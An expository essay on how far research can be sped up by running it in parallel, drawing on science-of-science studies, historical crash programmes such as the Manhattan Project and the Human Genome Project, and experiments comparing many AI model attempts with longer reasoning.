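If crowding makes new work less disruptive, science as a whole should have become less disruptive as it grew. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that it had, based on almost 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average disruptiveness score fell for decades, while the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant. This suggests that a much larger research workforce produced about as many breakthroughs as before.

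Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced the decline in disruptiveness to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, nobody can cite the paper together with its references, so a single citation gives it the maximum disruptiveness score of 1. An error in plotting software had left 972,161 papers with this score out of the published charts, although they remained in the analysis. In a random sample of 100 such papers with no recorded references, 93 did list references in the original document. Old records contain more of these errors than recent ones. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

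Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, defended the result using the dataset that their critics recommended. Both sides then published in *Nature* in August 2026. INSEAD, the business school that employs Park, reports that he and his colleagues still found a decline as large as the gap between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate when they used the critics' data, exclusions and statistical model. They also found that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books rather than research, and so would not be expected to list references.

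This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the critics have also softened their title since 2024. In the published version, they claim only that faulty data "can partially drive" the measured decline. Some decline probably remains after correcting the data, but its cause is uncertain because fishing out, crowding and longer reference lists could all produce it.

### Discoveries made more than once

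Lists of simultaneous discoveries give some idea of how often researchers duplicate each other's work, which citation studies cannot measure. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), lists 148 inventions and discoveries, such as calculus, that two or more people made independently. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and 34 involved between four and nine.

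These lists leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they do not directly show how common duplication is. But the numbers allow a guess. Suppose that researchers choose problems at random and that an average of μ people solve each problem. The chance that exactly k people solve a given problem is then

P(k) = μ^k · e^(−μ) / k!.

According to this formula, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is μ/3. Merton's ratio is 51/179, so μ is about 0.85. If so, 43% of the problems had no solver, 36% had one, and 21% had several. Doubling the number of researchers would raise the share of solved problems from 57% to 82%, a relative increase of about 43%. That corresponds to a parallelisation exponent of about 0.5.

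The same value of μ predicts less than one discovery with six independent discoverers, but Merton found eight such discoveries. Researchers evidently crowd onto some problems more than chance predicts. The list is also biased, because historians look hardest for rivals to famous discoverers and nobody records the people who gave up when they heard that somebody else had succeeded.

*Scooped!* (Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, 2025) studies races between teams of structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. These biologists deposit their results in a shared databank, and the dates show when separate teams worked on the same protein. Teams that lost a race were only about 2.5% less likely to publish and received about 20% fewer citations. The losing paper received about 45% of the two papers' combined citations. Other biologists evidently found the second paper useful, if only as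 confirmation of the first.

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and that teams finished work on them sooner but with less accurate results. The effect was weaker among researchers whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Racing can therefore produce a first result sooner but leave more errors for others to correct.

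### Soviet mathematics after 1990

The end of the Cold War was close to an experiment on the burden of knowledge. Western mathematicians had seen little Soviet work, and much of it became available within a few years of 1990. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in only some subfields, so the amount of new material to learn varied widely by subfield.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, found that teams grew in every subfield of mathematics, but grew more in those where the Soviet Union had been strong. Researchers in those subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised. Email and cheaper travel cannot easily explain the difference, because they were available to mathematicians in every subfield.

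This comparison is better evidence than a simple trend because the new knowledge arrived for political reasons. But Soviet mathematicians emigrated at the same time, which may have encouraged collaboration in the subfields they joined. The comparison also covers only how mathematicians organised their work, and does not show whether larger teams proved theorems faster.

George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) found that when Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects published less, and some moved to less prestigious institutions or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics grew much. This looks like an extreme case of the "stepping on toes" effect, in which additional researchers duplicate one another's work. However, the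 number of university posts and journal pages did not rise with the number of mathematicians, so competition for jobs could have produced the same result even if there were plenty of theorems left to prove.

### Group size in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can assign people to groups of different sizes, whereas real teams choose their own size. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people play a computer game in which they made arrowheads, a simple task, and fishing nets, a complicated one. Players could learn from each other's designs. Larger groups improved their designs more often, lost fewer skills, and were more likely to keep both skills.

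More examples do not always help. Nicolas Fay and colleagues (2019) asked 543 people to make paper planes after seeing planes by one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw four participants' planes had better ones to copy, but planes improved from one generation to the next only in the chains where each person saw one participant's planes. Fay and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have overloaded people's memory.

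The pattern of communication can matter as much as the number of people. In an experiment by Derex and Robert Boyd (2016), groups of the same size tried to develop a complex solution by combining earlier ones. In some groups, members could see everyone's results, and in others only some of them. Members of fully connected groups quickly copied whoever was ahead and all ended up on the same path. Partly connected groups kept several paths going and later combined them into solutions that no fully connected group found. Evans, who worked on the studies of team size and large fields, recommends in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech* that funders support many smaller and largely disconnected efforts.

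These games give clear evidence about cause, but the tasks are small, the experimenters know the best solutions, and testing a design takes seconds. The largest group had 16 people, so the results are weak evidence about a field with thousands.

### Which limits belong to people

Training time mainly limits human researchers, because copies of a trained model only need to read up on each new project. The copies would have much less reason to become narrow specialists than the inventors Jones studied.

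Career incentives also cause losses that are specific to humans, or at least to their institutions. Scientists hide their plans and rush promising work because most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. AI agents working for one organisation would have no reputation to protect and could share a list of what each is doing. If they work for competing companies, those companies may have the same reasons for secrecy and haste that scientists have now.

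A model can read far more papers than a person can, but it may also have far more to read. If every agent reads every other agent's reports, the total amount of reading grows with the square of the number of agents, as the number of contacts between Brooks's programmers does. Faster reading would therefore only delay the point at which agents have to select what they read. If they all selected in the same way, they could concentrate on the same few results, as Chu and Evans's researchers did.

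The calculation from Merton's list does not depend on the researchers being human, since duplication can affect any group whose members choose problems without knowing what the others have chosen. A shared list of chosen problems would prevent accidental duplication, but not the convergence that Derex and Boyd observed, which happened because copying the leader is sensible for each individual. For a group to keep pursuing several approaches, some members have to continue with ideas that currently look worse. An organisation could assign AI agents it controls to do this, which is much harder with scientists who need to publish.

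Serial depth limits people and machines alike, because neither can build on a discovery that nobody has made yet.

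## Case studies of research run in parallel on a large scale

Large programmes with a single goal have budgets, staff counts and dates, so they leave better evidence of how long research took than citation records, which show who worked together but rarely for how long. The four programmes described here, in physics, genetics, medicine and mathematics, differ greatly in how much of the work people could divide.

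### The Manhattan Project

Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier. In 1942, American scientists were working on three main ways to separate the two: deflecting charged atoms with magnets, forcing uranium gas through a very fine barrier (gaseous diffusion), and spinning the gas in centrifuges. A fourth route avoided separation by using a reactor to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which also works in a bomb.

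According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), the US Department of Energy's history, the scientists in charge could not pick a favourite and in May 1942 recommended pursuing all four methods. Expert opinion kept changing. In 1941, a British committee had dismissed every method except gaseous diffusion. By the autumn of 1942, the electromagnetic method looked most promising, and the Americans briefly considered relying on it alone. In November they cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing from vibration. Within weeks, reviewers ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted the electromagnetic method. Nelson's theory of parallel paths favours trying several approaches when nobody knows which is best, as was the case here.

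The project also overlapped stages that engineers normally complete in order. It skipped pilot plants for the three surviving methods and went straight to full-scale factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing the plutonium plant on 1 December 1942, a day before a reactor first sustained a chain reaction. Gosling reports that the haste led to intermittent shutdowns and extensive troubleshooting once the factories started trial runs.

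Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944 (Wellerstein, 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). Because many workers left and were replaced, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand people at most, less than 2% of the peak workforce. Most of the others built or ran factories, work that can easily be divided among many people. Gosling puts spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but monthly figures that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article add up to only about $1.75 billion by August 1945 and reach $2.2 billion at the end of 1946.

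In 1940, a laboratory instrument that separated uranium with magnets would have needed 27,000 years to produce a gram of uranium-235. British scientists thought that a bomb needed about ten kilograms, which 270 million of these instruments would have taken a year to produce. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley therefore had to design far more productive machines before anyone could usefully build them in large numbers.

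The plutonium route to the bomb required a long series of steps that had to be done in order. Physicists needed a working reactor to make plutonium in quantity, and Los Alamos needed plutonium from a reactor to measure how it behaved. In 1944, those measurements showed that the chain reaction would start too early in Thin Man, the laboratory's gun design, which would have fired one piece of plutonium into another. Los Alamos therefore switched to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives. A small group there had been studying implosion since 1943, so the laboratory already had some work to build on. It tested an implosion bomb on 16 July 1945.

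The rival methods of enriching uranium ended up as stages of one process. Engineers had added a plant for thermal diffusion, a method that the Americans had set aside in 1940. In 1945 that plant's slightly enriched uranium fed the gaseous diffusion plant, whose output fed the electromagnetic separators. The project also had four heavy-water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for its reactors, but graphite worked, so this backup went largely unused.

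Nobody can say exactly how much time the parallel routes saved. A programme that followed the British committee's advice and built only gaseous diffusion plants would probably have finished later, because at the end of 1942 there was serious doubt whether a reliable barrier would be ready before the war ended. In a 2022 analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research centre, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that some parts of the project had several routes to success, while in others every step was necessary. Extra money could protect against the failure of one route only in the parts that had several.

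The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Wellerstein cites estimates that the project used about 600,000 people. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen American designs, so they could avoid much of the uncertainty. They still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium in a country devastated by war. This suggests that the industrial steps alone took several years, even with a very large workforce.

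### The Human Genome Project

The human genome consists of about three billion chemical letters, divided into chromosomes. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (2024) explains that no machine can read a chromosome from end to end, so biologists read short pieces and join those that overlap. The international Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a 15-year plan, after decades of work on methods.

The work of reading the genome's letters was easy to divide. *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* describes how biologists cut the genome into fragments of about 150,000 letters and used bacteria to copy them. Covering three billion letters takes at least 20,000 such fragments, and different centres could work on different ones. In *Stable in a Genome of Instability*, an interview with Gitschier, the geneticist Evan Eichler recalls that researchers had their own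 chromosomes to work on and reported their results at a workshop for each chromosome. China joined late and took about 1% of the genome. *The international Human Genome Project (HGP) and China's contribution* says this required 500,000 successful sequencing reactions in six months.

Within each fragment, an early method called chromosome walking had to proceed in order, because each reading showed where the next one should start. Suppose a machine reads 500 letters at a time. Walking along a fragment of 150,000 letters then takes at least 300 readings, one after another. Shotgun sequencing avoids this by breaking many copies of the fragment at random places and reading all the pieces at once. With 2,400 readings, each letter appears in eight of them on average, and the chance that a given letter appears in none is

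e^(−8) ≈ 0.0003,

so about 50 of the 150,000 letters remain unread. The shotgun method does eight times as much reading to remove almost all of the waiting. China's half a million reactions fit this calculation, since at 500 letters each they would cover 30 million letters about eight times.

Assembling the pieces was harder to divide among laboratories than reading them. The genome contains many repeated passages, and a short piece from one of them could belong in several places. More short readings do not resolve this, however many laboratories produce them. The Human Genome Project therefore aimed at only about 90% of the genome and left out the most repetitive regions. Researchers using machines that read much longer pieces published a complete human genome in 2022.

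Laboratories also had to develop their methods in stages. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the project's rules on sharing data, describes how laboratories in Cambridge and St Louis first worked on the much smaller genome of a worm. By August 1993 they had read more than two million letters of it, and it was becoming clear that the human genome would need much larger facilities. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, opened one near Cambridge that year. In 1996, the leading centres agreed in Bermuda to release new sequences within about a day, so that each centre could use the others' results without waiting for publication.

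In 1998, the company Celera set out to apply the shotgun method to the entire genome at once. *Ethical considerations in utilizing artificial intelligence*, an article on the project's archives, recounts that Celera and the public project announced a first version together in June 2000. Celera had taken about two years and the public project ten, but this comparison overstates Celera's advantage, because it used methods that others had developed and data that the public project had released. The public project finished its final version in 2003, two years ahead of schedule and at a cost of about $3 billion. Better machines and competition from Celera, as well as the number of centres, contributed to the speed.

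### The first Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, including 18 to 30 months of laboratory and animal tests before the first human trial, according to *COVID-19 vaccines*. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year, although *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* notes that they went through the same steps as other vaccines. The table gives the dates for the vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health. The first two dates come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

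| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Final design to first volunteer | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| First volunteer to start of the large (phase 3) trial | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Start of the large trial to emergency authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

The first stage was 16 to 28 months shorter than usual. Earlier research accounts for much of this. Researchers had spent decades learning to make vaccines from messenger RNA, and work on a related coronavirus had already shown how to hold the virus's spike protein in a useful shape. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* reports that American companies could use data from other vaccines based on similar technology. They could also run laboratory and animal studies at the same time as human trials instead of before them. It is hard to say how many of the months saved came from this overlap and how many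 from the earlier research, but without that research no design would have been ready to test in January.

Manufacturing doses while the trials were still running saved time after authorisation. Companies normally wait for a trial to succeed before paying for large-scale production. The American programme Operation Warp Speed put more than $18 billion into development and into buying hundreds of millions of doses before the trials had finished. For example, *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (2025) says the government promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a working vaccine. The first doses were therefore ready when authorisation came, although authorisation itself came no sooner. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the doses already made would have been worthless.

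Enrolling more volunteers could shorten part of the large trial. The trial had to continue until enough volunteers had caught the disease to show whether the vaccinated ones caught it less often. If, for example, 1% of unvaccinated volunteers fall ill each month and the trial needs 150 cases among them, this takes a month with 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers and about two weeks with 30,000. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* describes how an American network of trial sites and laboratories used common procedures for several vaccines, which let researchers test them side by side and compare the results.

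But Moderna's volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and American regulators wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second dose. Together these take about three months per person, however large the trial is, and account for most of the 144 days.

In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing the large vaccine trial with a challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* recounts that the three expected to save months, and that others feared an ordinary trial would stall if the virus became rare. A challenge trial would have removed the wait for infections, but not the time between doses. The developers of the first vaccines used ordinary trials, which finished quickly because the virus was common.

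### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao started an online project to answer about 22 million small questions in algebra. They concern magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members to give a member of the set. Addition of whole numbers is an example. Some magmas obey laws, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and a magma that obeys one law may have to obey another. The project took the 4,694 simplest laws and asked of each one whether it implies each of the others, which makes

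4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

questions. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, report that more than fifty contributors and their programs had answered all of them by 14 April 2025.

The work was very easy to divide because contributors could settle most of the questions separately. Many answers also follow from others; for example, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. The contributors therefore needed only 10,657 direct proofs that one law implies another and 586,925 direct refutations, and programs derived the rest.

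Refuting an implication takes only one magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second. A program tried every magma with up to four members, about 4.3 billion in all, and refuted more than 96% of the false implications in 165 hours of processor time. There are about 3 × 10^17 magmas with five members. Even if the program skipped equivalent cases, at the same speed it would need roughly 5,500 years on one processor to try them. A large enough computer cluster could do that, but it might gain little, because random samples of these magmas produced few new refutations. Contributors made more progress by working out which special kinds of magma to search.

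The serial part of the project was a small number of hard questions. About two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. Contributors combined many of the project's techniques to find the hardest refutation. Finding and checking it took several months, and the final proof was just over 4,000 lines long. A related pair of questions about finite magmas remained unanswered. As with the screening of vaccine candidates, most cases could be finished quickly, but the completion date depended on the slowest.

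### Why machine checking let more people take part

Mathematical collaborations usually have fewer than ten people, who check each other's work. That becomes impractical with fifty strangers, who make 1,225 pairs. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project instead wrote their proofs in Lean, a language precise enough for a small program to check every step. The project could accept any proof that passed, whether it came from Tao, a stranger or software.

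The earlier Polymath projects had no such check. Timothy Gowers began the first in 2009 by inviting readers of his blog to help prove a theorem in combinatorics. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had probably succeeded. Bolan and colleagues point out that Polymath projects needed human moderators to review and combine contributions. If moderators can review ten contributions a day, a project can accept only ten a day, whether it has 20 contributors or 2,000, but Lean removed this limit for proofs.

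The Busy Beaver Challenge, another large project, had already shown that the approach could work. Its volunteers analysed about 180 million simple computing machines to settle how long such machines can run before stopping, and they confirmed the answer with Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean.

The Equational Theories Project also used an automatic task list that let only one person claim a task at a time, because machine checking would not have stopped two people from proving the same thing. Tao had kept such a list by hand in an earlier Lean project, which took a lot of his time.

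Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still needed to check that the statement meant what its writer intended. Organisers had to review definitions, maintain the software and help contributors who were stuck. Bolan and colleagues say that starting with too few organisers led to poor choices that were hard to undo. For example, contributors developed a theory of one kind of magma before noticing that Lean's library already had one.

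### What crash programmes cost in general

All four programmes are famous partly because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample. Gosling records that Germany's wartime work on fission left it little closer to a bomb in 1945 than in 1939, though Germany never committed resources on the American scale. In 1984, the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, after many trials, there was still no effective vaccine. Parallel research would probably look less productive if the programmes had been chosen before anyone knew their outcomes.

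Studies of ordinary projects avoid some of this bias. Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, used managers' estimates to examine how the cost of 29 new products depended on how quickly companies developed them. They also examined how far companies overlapped the stages of development. The cost estimates depend on managers knowing what a faster or slower project would have cost.

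Scherer (1966) showed in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* why speed can become increasingly expensive. Suppose a team has ten approaches, each of which has a 20% chance of success, takes one period and costs one unit. The team stops after the first period with a success, or when it has tried all ten. Its chance of succeeding is 89% in every row of the table.

| Approaches tried at once | Expected periods | Expected cost |
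|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 4.96 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Trying two at a time saves nearly two periods and costs only 11% more, while going from five to ten saves a third of a period and costs 51% more. The calculation leaves out learning from earlier failures or other teams. Scherer expected the benefits of exchanging ideas and sharing equipment to outweigh the extra cost of parallel work only in slow projects.

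Evidence from construction is mixed on whether faster projects cost more. Teece (2008) examined 20 projects in which companies built factories abroad using American technology, and found that finishing sooner cost more. The effect was stronger for large projects and for technology that nobody had used commercially before, and the Manhattan Project's factories fit both descriptions. But *Time Compression (Dis)economies* (2019), a study of 459 oil and gas projects, estimated that going faster would have saved money in 88% of them, by an average of $6.3 million for each month saved. Many ordinary projects apparently run more slowly than the speed that would cost least, perhaps because of poor management, so they can speed up considerably before their costs rise. The result may not apply to research, because these projects were investments in production and the companies mostly knew what they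 were building.

In Scherer's model, the more benefit a result brings in each period it is available, the more approaches should be tried at once. A vaccine that could end a pandemic is worth so much per month that governments can reasonably pay for several candidates and expect to waste most of the money. The same spending would be hard to justify for most research, even if it saved just as many months.

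## Experiments on AI: many attempts against one longer attempt

An AI model can attempt the same problem thousands of times with no memory of its earlier attempts, and experimenters can control how much computing goes into each attempt. This lets them compare parallel and sequential work much more directly than historians, who cannot rerun the Manhattan Project with half as many parallel routes.

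A model can use more computation on one question in two main ways. It can produce many independent answers, which differ because it chooses each token partly at random, and a person or program then picks one. It can also reason for longer before it answers, writing out a chain of thought, a series of steps that it can build on or correct. Ten answers of 1,000 tokens and one answer of 10,000 use the same number of tokens, but the model can generate the ten short ones in parallel, which takes about a tenth of the time.

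### Coverage

Coverage is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 95% after 299. Ten attempts are nearly ten times as likely to produce a success as one, but later attempts add less because an earlier one is more likely to have succeeded already.

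Average coverage over many problems rises more slowly, because some problems are much harder than others. Suppose a test has four equal groups of problems, with success rates per attempt of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The average is 2.8%, and the table compares this test with one in which every problem has that success rate.

| Attempts per problem | Solved if all problems are equally hard | Solved if difficulty varies |
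|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 91% |

From ten attempts onwards, each tenfold increase solves roughly another quarter of the varied problems. The easy ones are solved early, and the rest need far more attempts. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the same pattern in real models, where each newly solved problem often takes exponentially more computing after the easy ones are solved.

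### Thousands of attempts at the same problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the share of problems that models solved at least once in up to 10,000 attempts per problem, using five benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems). On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of reported issues in real software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system then available solved 43% in a single attempt.

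On most of the benchmarks, the share c of problems solved within k attempts roughly followed the curve

c = e^(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the benchmark. If the curve passed exactly through the two SWE-bench results, a thousand attempts would solve about 65% of the issues, so quadrupling the attempts from 250 would add only about nine percentage points.

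Repeated attempts could still be good value. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

More attempts help little when the chance of success is close to zero. On a benchmark of competitive programming, 10,000 attempts raised the share of problems solved by the small model Gemma-2B from 0.02% to 7.1%, but none of the eight Pythia models solved any. On a set of mathematics problems, the tiny model Pythia-160M reached the right final answer to 57% in 10,000 attempts, but the scoring ignored the reasoning, so some of those answers were probably guesses. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers by a larger model to easier problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%.

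### Recognising the right answer

A problem counts towards coverage if any attempt is right, even if nobody can tell which one. A program can check every attempt at a mathematical proof written in Lean, so an increase in coverage there means an equal increase in solved problems. Most other answers are harder to check.

The simplest way to choose among attempts is to vote, taking the most common answer. If a model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and no wrong answer in more than 10%, a vote among many attempts will almost always be right. If 40% of attempts instead make the same mistake, the vote will almost always choose that mistake, and extra attempts make this more certain. Voting therefore cannot find the rare correct answers that thousands of attempts are meant to produce.

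Brown and colleagues found a large gap between producing right answers and choosing them. On the mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. They tried choosing answers by voting and with a reward model, a separate AI model that scores answers, but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

An imperfect checker also limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts ten right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a one-in-six chance of being right, and generating a million answers would not change that. Even software tests can be unreliable. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it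 on another.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that, with newer models, choosing well among answers can matter more than producing another. They had each of five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 programming problems and then judge its own three. At least one program was right in 457 of the 500 cases, but the judge's choice was right in only 376. Much of the loss came from cases where the judge returned no choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases raised the number of right choices to 437. Choosing instead whichever program passed the most of the few examples published with each problem raised it to 453 and cost less than using a judge.

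Mathematics problems come with no such examples. Judging with the same fallback solved 186 of 292 problems, and voting solved 182, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting also cost 12% to 21% less. On tasks where the model had to operate apps or a computer terminal, neither drafting several plans nor reviewing its own work raised the average score. Many of those runs failed before the model carried out any plan, so they are weak evidence about whether comparing plans is useful.

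Today's cheap models can make repeated attempts unnecessary. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of the 100 programming problems in one attempt each, so further attempts could have added at most one. In mathematics, three attempts and a judge raised its score from 46 to 52 out of 60, at $0.18 per problem at peak prices. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt each, at $0.10 per problem. At off-peak prices, DeepSeek with three attempts and a judge would have been slightly cheaper than Opus, but still less accurate.

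### Equal computing: results in favour of longer reasoning

A fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared voting among three, six or nine independent chains of reasoning with running the same number of steps in sequence, where each step could build on the previous ones. They tested five openly available models on three sets of mathematics and science questions, allowing 4,096 tokens per chain or step. The sequential method did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest difference was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, where Qwen3-235B solved 23 problems sequentially and nine by voting.

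The limit of 4,096 tokens may explain part of that difference. Hard competition problems can take much longer to work through, so an independent chain may have reached the limit before finishing, while the sequential method could continue in the next step. On graduate-level science questions, the gap for three of the five models was at most about four percentage points.

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) tested a model on 456 hard competitive programming problems. In the sequential method, the model wrote a program, checked it by reasoning about it, and wrote a new version to fix any faults it found. In the parallel method, it wrote up to 16 programs independently and chose the one its own checks rated highest. A single attempt solved about 34% of the problems. With around 160,000 tokens per problem, the sequential method solved 49% and the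 parallel method 45%.

The sequential method stopped improving at about 55%, after about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such sequences and choosing the best program raised the figure to 61%, but took 7.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many. The extra sequences presumably helped because they explored different approaches. Because they ran at the same time, they added much less to the waiting time than to the number of tokens used.

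Better checking would also have helped. In an earlier version of the system, eight independent attempts included a correct program for about 54% of problems. The model chose a correct program for 43% of problems with one check per program, and for 48% with eight.

### Equal computing: results in favour of more attempts

Making a model reason for longer can also lower its accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tested a small model on school arithmetic problems, which it normally answered in 385 tokens. When the researchers raised the budget to 16,000 tokens by repeatedly prompting the model to wait and think more, accuracy fell by 11.8%. When they used the same budget for parallel chains of reasoning, accuracy rose by 10.1%.

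The problems were easy and the model had already finished when the experimenters told it to continue, so it had more opportunities to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Giving a model more room to reason about a problem it has not finished is different. Still, other research has found a similar effect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, finds that accuracy typically rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that longer reasoning can lower accuracy on questions that mainly require facts. More reasoning is unlikely to help a model with a fact it never learned, such as a date.

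Other comparisons come out nearly even. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared eight quick attempts with one attempt with longer reasoning on three programming benchmarks. On the first, accuracy was almost the same, but the quick attempts took less than half the time and energy. On the second, the longer attempt was 1.3 percentage points more accurate and also faster. On the third, the quick attempts were 1.3 percentage points more accurate and took about as long.

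Whether many attempts work better than one longer attempt seems to depend on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six leading models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on the research-level mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, though they used only 12 of its problems. On a software benchmark, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added just 0.3 points. They also compared one long run with several shorter runs using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget helped most with self-contained questions and least when the model had to work in a lasting environment, such as a set of program files, probably because each new run has to explore the files again.

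In the usual design of language model, each new token requires computation over all the earlier ones, so the computation needed for a long chain of reasoning grows faster than its length. Comparisons that count only tokens therefore understate how much computation a single very long chain needs. Zhang and colleagues divided the reasoning into shorter rounds partly to avoid this extra computation.

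### Problems that more attempts cannot shorten

Some problems seem to require many steps that must be done one after another, whatever method people use to solve them. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses sudoku as an example. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one, each square depends on others.

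The formal definition concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. To add up 1,000 numbers, 500 people could each add one pair, then 250 people could add the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds, and a million numbers take only 20. A problem is parallel if the number of rounds grows very slowly and the number of workers stays within reason. Liu and colleagues call all other problems inherently serial. Most computer scientists believe that some problems with fairly quick step-by-step solutions are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

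One likely example of a problem that has to be solved step by step starts with a row of cells, each on or off. A simple rule produces the next row by setting each cell from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. For certain rules, there is probably no general way to find the thousandth row much faster than by working through the rows before it. Predicting the exact paths of many colliding balls is similar, because each collision affects later ones. The Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that many important AI tasks, including mathematical reasoning and planning, have this structure, so progress on them requires more sequential steps, not just more processors.

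An attempt that is too short to work through every step can guess the missing ones, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of guesses, as the number of experiments does when laboratories run every one that might come next. If an attempt has to guess ten steps with two possible results each, its chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 1,024, whereas an attempt with room for all the steps would find the answer. *Let Me Think!* (2025) finds a similar gap between short and long attempts when models have to decide whether a path connects two points in a network. However, once the chains of reasoning in its experiments were long enough, extra computation helped more when used for additional chains than for longer ones.

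Merrill and Sabharwal connected this limit to the design of language models in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that process every token of a question at once through a fixed number of layers. This lets developers train them on thousands of chips in parallel, but a long question gets no more sequential steps than a short one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a transformer stores its numbers with limited precision, circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute whatever it computes in one pass. If a widely held conjecture about computation is true, such a transformer cannot reliably solve systems of linear equations in a single pass. They speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

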